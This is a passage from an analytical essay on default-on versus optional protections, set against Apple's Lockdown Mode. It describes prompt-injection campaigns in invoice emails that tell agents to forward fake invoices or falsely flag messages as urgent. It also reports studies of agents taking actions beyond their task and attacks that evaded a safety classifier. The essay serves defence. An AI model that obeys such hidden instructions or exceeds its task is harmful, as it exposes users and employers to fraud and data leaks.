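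Even a model that never followed instructions from strangers could pass on false information from them. If the forged email to the accountant contained no instructions for the assistant, an accurate summary would repeat the false account number.

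## Whether protection should be on by default

All four defenses inconvenience users, whether through unfinished tasks, missing functions or extra checks. A company can turn them on for all its customers or only for those who ask for protection. The right choice depends mainly on how many customers attackers are likely to reach and how much the protection bothers everyone else.

Apple turned on BlastDoor and memory tagging by default for everyone whose phone supports them, because owners hardly notice these protections, but it made Lockdown Mode optional. The same division may not suit AI agents, which are far cheaper to attack than phones.

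### The price and reach of phone attacks

Apple tells customers that mercenary spyware attacks often cost millions of dollars and that only extremely well-funded operations can use them effectively, according to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026). The cost figure is rough. The two exploits in Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9 took about 11 person-weeks to write, which would cost far less than a million dollars in salaries. But a spyware company also has to pay for failed research, for replacing exploits when phone makers fix the bugs, and for running the operation.

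On October 31, 2026, Apple confirmed that it had sent a new round of threat alerts to users in 110 countries. It did not say whether the attacks had succeeded. The number of countries is also a poor guide to the number of people alerted. If Apple had alerted 1,000 people in each country, which may be far too many, the total would be 110,000, or about one in 9,000 of an assumed billion iPhone users.

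The Citizen Lab reports that investigators have found at least 14 people in Serbia who were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, in the run-up to local elections in March. They included protesters, activists and members of opposition parties. The SHARE Foundation, the Serbian group that led the investigation, presumes that 11 of the devices were infected because their owners received Apple's alerts. A prosecutor who had investigated corruption in a failed Belgrade project also received an alert.

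Fourteen people is a tiny share of Serbia's population, which supports Apple's decision to make Lockdown Mode optional. But an optional mode protects only people who know they are in danger, and a student at a protest may not expect an attack that costs millions of dollars. Citizen Lab confirmed that one student's phone was infected, but the student had it examined only after Apple sent an alert.

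Phone attacks appear to be reaching people whom nobody singled out. The websites in Sekoia's October report attacked any vulnerable phone that loaded them. iDrop News' *The iPhone’s Lockdown Mode Is Still a Hacker’s Worst Nightmare* mentions hacking toolkits such as DarkSword, which could let less skilled attackers use other people's exploits. But this is weak evidence that ordinary criminals have zero-click exploits for messaging apps. In both cases the phones' makers had already fixed the flaws, so an automatic update would protect most people better than Lockdown Mode, without removing any functions.

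The argument for keeping the mode optional would weaken if AI models like the one Calif uses made new exploits cheap.

### Instructions for AI assistants in real email

Email fraud already operates on a scale that no phone exploit has approached. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in August 2026 Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails in which fraudsters posed as company executives and told accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. One successful email would have earned the fraudsters almost $50,000, so they had little reason to choose their victims carefully.

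That campaign targeted people, but adding an instruction for an AI assistant to the same emails would take the sender almost no effort. In October 2026, two email security companies described criminals doing this.

Sublime Security found emails with fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the visible part of each email appeared to come from the target company's chief executive or cofounder and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained a hidden instruction for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice, apparently to the same company's accounts-payable department.

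A ban on sending data outside the company wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the destination was internal. The payments staff would have received the forwarded invoice from a senior colleague's address, which might have made it more convincing. An administrator following OpenAI's guidance could reasonably have classed forwarding mail within the company as only a medium risk.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an example from Barracuda in which the attacker used the assistant to persuade the recipient. The email carried a malicious attachment and an instruction meant to make the assistant summarize the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Either attack could work on an assistant that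 can only write summaries.

Neither report shows that an agent's mistake cost anyone money. When Sublime tried its sample on several models, some never mentioned the hidden instruction, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the attack and recommended reporting it. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was.

Before then, most prompt injections from criminals were instead meant to make AI security filters classify a malicious email as harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that this was the purpose of almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real mail. A researcher who had seen a few dozen such emails in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals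 were developing tools aimed at AI agents.

Sublime and Barracuda sell protection against these emails, so they have a reason to publicize them. But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent forwarded a fake invoice and somebody paid it, the company would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine what the agent did.

The two threats are therefore hard to compare. Phone attacks have done proven, serious harm to a small number of people. Injected emails could reach anyone with an assistant, but nobody has yet publicly shown that they have harmed anyone. A company that restricts agents for everyone is acting on a forecast, though a reasonable one, because criminals already send millions of fake invoices and are now testing whether agents will help them.

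### How often people approve harmful actions

Many companies try to avoid choosing between a restricted agent and an unrestricted one by having the agent ask the user before it acts. This keeps every function available, but it works only if users read what they are approving.

Developers using Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they can be critical when a question seems worth their attention.

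People become less careful as they answer more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Unnecessary prompts therefore make later ones less useful.

Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns companies against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

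People outside the software industry were not much stricter than programmers, who might be unusually impatient. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, appointments and travel. The task required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

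Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven actions. In another group, a model decided which actions needed approval. It correctly referred all seven to the participants, but they approved 46% of them.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of such actions, the worst result of the three groups, yet they felt as much in control as everyone else.

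These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The money and messages weren't real, and some participants may have been happy to have a lounge pass. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that set its own rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the study is a reason to be wary of letting customers design their own protection, because most will put off the decision until they are busy.

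Better permission prompts help, but they take longer to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent put the full invoice data in the file instead, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

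| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

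Each version had only 20 volunteers, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance, though the overall trend is clearer. Someone who handled 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the simplest kind or 55 minutes on the best kind, and even with the best kind would approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Software that blocked actions without asking the user did better in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where a file's contents came from, and for one agent it cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor sometimes blocked legitimate work, but fatigue doesn't affect it as it can affect a person who has to approve actions.

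Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so people who don't write code now get it too.

Auto mode is better than a prompt that nobody reads, but it makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The strengthened classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. Those attacks were designed to be difficult, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use. Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code, so they may not apply to an assistant that handles invoices.

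### Use of hardened modes and what people lose

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and OpenAI don't appear to have published how many people use their hardened modes. This is a serious gap, because even an optional mode that works well protects few people if few of its intended users turn it on.

The available evidence suggests that many of those users don't know about Lockdown Mode. Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024) got that impression from their not-yet-published interviews with democracy activists in several countries. They also cite a 2020 study in which only five of 50 Black Lives Matter activists worried about someone hacking their devices. An activist who worries more about arrest than hacking is unlikely to look for a setting that blocks malicious attachments.

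Mader also used an iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months and kept detailed notes. Some restrictions, such as limits on sharing contacts and destinations, weren't in Apple's description. The phone showed many notifications about things it had blocked, but they rarely had anything to do with a real threat. Mader and colleagues concluded that the notifications mostly annoyed the user and did little to help detect attacks. They wanted Apple to explain more precisely whom the mode is for and to let people adjust individual restrictions.

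One researcher's experience can't show how most people would react, and the researcher wasn't a likely target. Others had fewer complaints, including the YouTube channel Techlore, which tried the mode for two months and reported little inconvenience. People with a reason to use it can evidently tolerate it, but Apple would have much more trouble persuading everyone else to accept it.

Another disadvantage of an optional mode is that it can draw attention to the people who use it. The company Cryptee has shown that a website can detect whether a visitor's iPhone is in Lockdown Mode. When few people use the mode, turning it on marks someone as expecting to be attacked, which it wouldn't do if everyone had it on. Being detected can protect users from spyware operators who give up when they see the mode is on, but it could also help a government find dissidents.

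There is even less information about what people lose when an AI agent can't browse or act. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many tasks ChatGPT fails to complete in Lockdown Mode. CaMeL's rules about halved the number of banking tasks an agent completed, but Lockdown Mode works differently, so that figure is only a rough guide.

Anthropic's data gives some idea of how much interruptions slow people down. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may exist because the most productive teams adopted auto mode first. Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

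### Three policies for an email agent

Suppose an email agent has a strict setting that lets it read, search, summarize and draft. In this setting, ordinary software stops it from sending mail, opening live web pages, running code with network access, or changing files, payments and settings. The agent's maker could apply this setting in three ways.

An AI company could turn protection on permanently for everyone, including people who have never heard of prompt injection. But the agent could then no longer finish many of the jobs people wanted it for, and some customers would switch to a less restricted product. Schneier, in *Apple's Lockdown Mode*, notes that it is common to give up security for usability. Competition between AI companies makes that more tempting.

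A vendor could instead leave protection off by default and let customers turn it on. Nobody would lose a feature without choosing to, and people at unusual risk could protect themselves. The evidence on prompts and on Lockdown Mode suggests that this would leave most people unprotected, including many who need protection.

The third policy applies the setting only while a task involves outside content. The agent starts with its usual powers, and the software withdraws them as soon as it adds a stranger's email to the model's prompt. The powers return in a new session that contains none of that text. FIDES and Meta's Rule of Two use much the same idea.

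iPhone owners can do something similar by hand. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that they can turn on Lockdown Mode for a particular situation and turn it off when they are safely home, although the phone has to restart each time. They have to guess when an attack might come, because a malicious message can arrive at any moment. An agent's software doesn't have to guess, because it knows when it is about to give the model an email.

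The software has to identify which emails come from outside, and the October campaigns show how difficult that can be. Barracuda's sample had the same address in its "From" and "To" fields, so it looked like internal mail. The attackers Sublime reported wanted the agent to forward their email, which would then have come from a real colleague. Trusting every message from a company address would fail in both cases. The software needs labels like CaMeL's, which stay with the text when someone forwards, summarizes or saves it. The labels also have to cover the agent's memory, or an instruction from a stranger's email could return in a later session.

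A simple calculation shows why one policy may not suit everyone. Strict protection is worth its cost when:

`p × s × L > c`

Here *p* is the chance that an attack would succeed within a year without the protection, *s* is the share of those attacks that the protection stops, *L* is the loss from one attack, and *c* is what the protection costs the user in a year.

No one has measured these values for email agents, so the following figures are invented, except for the $88,000 invoice. Suppose the protection stops 80% of attacks. It takes a home user two minutes a day, worth about $243 a year at $20 an hour, and a successful attack would cost them $2,000. The protection is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a successful attack without it is above about 15%. A finance clerk loses 10 minutes on each of 230 working days, worth about $1,533 a year at $40 an hour. But an attack could cost the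 firm $88,000, so the protection is worthwhile if the chance is above about 2%.

| | Strict for everyone | Strict for those who choose it | Strict while outside content is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Protects sources even if the journalist doesn't know the risk | Works only if the journalist knows about the setting and keeps it on | Protects sources while the agent reads tips, if the labels are right |
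| Finance clerk | Stops the agent from paying or forwarding invoices | The clerk has the inconvenience, but the employer has the loss | Almost the same as strict for everyone, because most invoices come from outside |
| Home user | Prevents automatic replies and bookings | Few people would turn it on | Prevents automatic action only when the agent has read outside mail |

The formula doesn't work well for a journalist, because a leak can send a source to prison, and the source has no say in the settings. A journalist also can't refuse mail from strangers, since some of it contains tips. Strict protection should therefore be permanent for any mailbox that contains messages from confidential sources, and the newsroom should turn it on for the whole staff. Otherwise, one wrongly labeled email could expose someone, and nobody could undo the damage. The journalist can still search public records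 with a separate agent that has no access to that mailbox.

The same journalist should probably use Lockdown Mode on the phone as well, and turn it on before an alert arrives. An optional mode works reasonably well here, provided someone tells the journalist about it. Newsrooms and groups that support activists may do more good by telling journalists and activists about the mode than Apple could by imposing it on a billion people.

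Letting the finance clerk choose the setting is the worst of the three policies. The clerk would lose time every day to prevent a loss that falls on the employer, and would be under pressure to pay suppliers on time. The employer should choose the strict setting instead. Making the agent strict only for outside content would have almost the same effect, because most of the clerk's work involves outside content.

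Even the strict setting wouldn't stop an agent from describing a fake invoice as urgent. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, but an approval button is weak protection if people approve a quarter of unsafe requests under the best conditions tested. Trent recommends calling the supplier back to verify a change. A call to a number already in the firm's records takes a few minutes, and nothing in the email can affect the answer. The call is needed only when an account is new or has changed, so the clerk won't become careless from repetition.

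A home user has less to lose and more to gain from an agent that acts, so keeping strict protection on permanently would be hard to justify for someone whose agent mostly tracks parcels and replies to the school. But home users are also the least likely to turn on an optional mode, and Yan's participants show what happens when such people set their own rules.

Being strict only while outside content is present suits this person best. If a plumber emails a quote, the agent can read it and draft a reply, and the user presses "send". This is still a kind of approval prompt, but people may read a letter in their own name more carefully than a technical command. If the agent hasn't read any outside mail, it can add a dental appointment to the calendar or send a named photo to a relative at the user's request without asking for approval. The policy limits the agent most overnight, when it can draft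 replies but nobody is awake to send them.

This is also the best default for customers in general, with the permanent setting available to employers and anyone else who wants it. It restricts the agent only when a stranger could be influencing it, so customers have less reason to turn it off. Most email products can't yet label outside text reliably as people forward and save it. Until they can, a company could treat the whole mailbox as outside content. Users would lose some automatic handling of mail from colleagues and friends, but the software wouldn't have to decide which messages really came from them.
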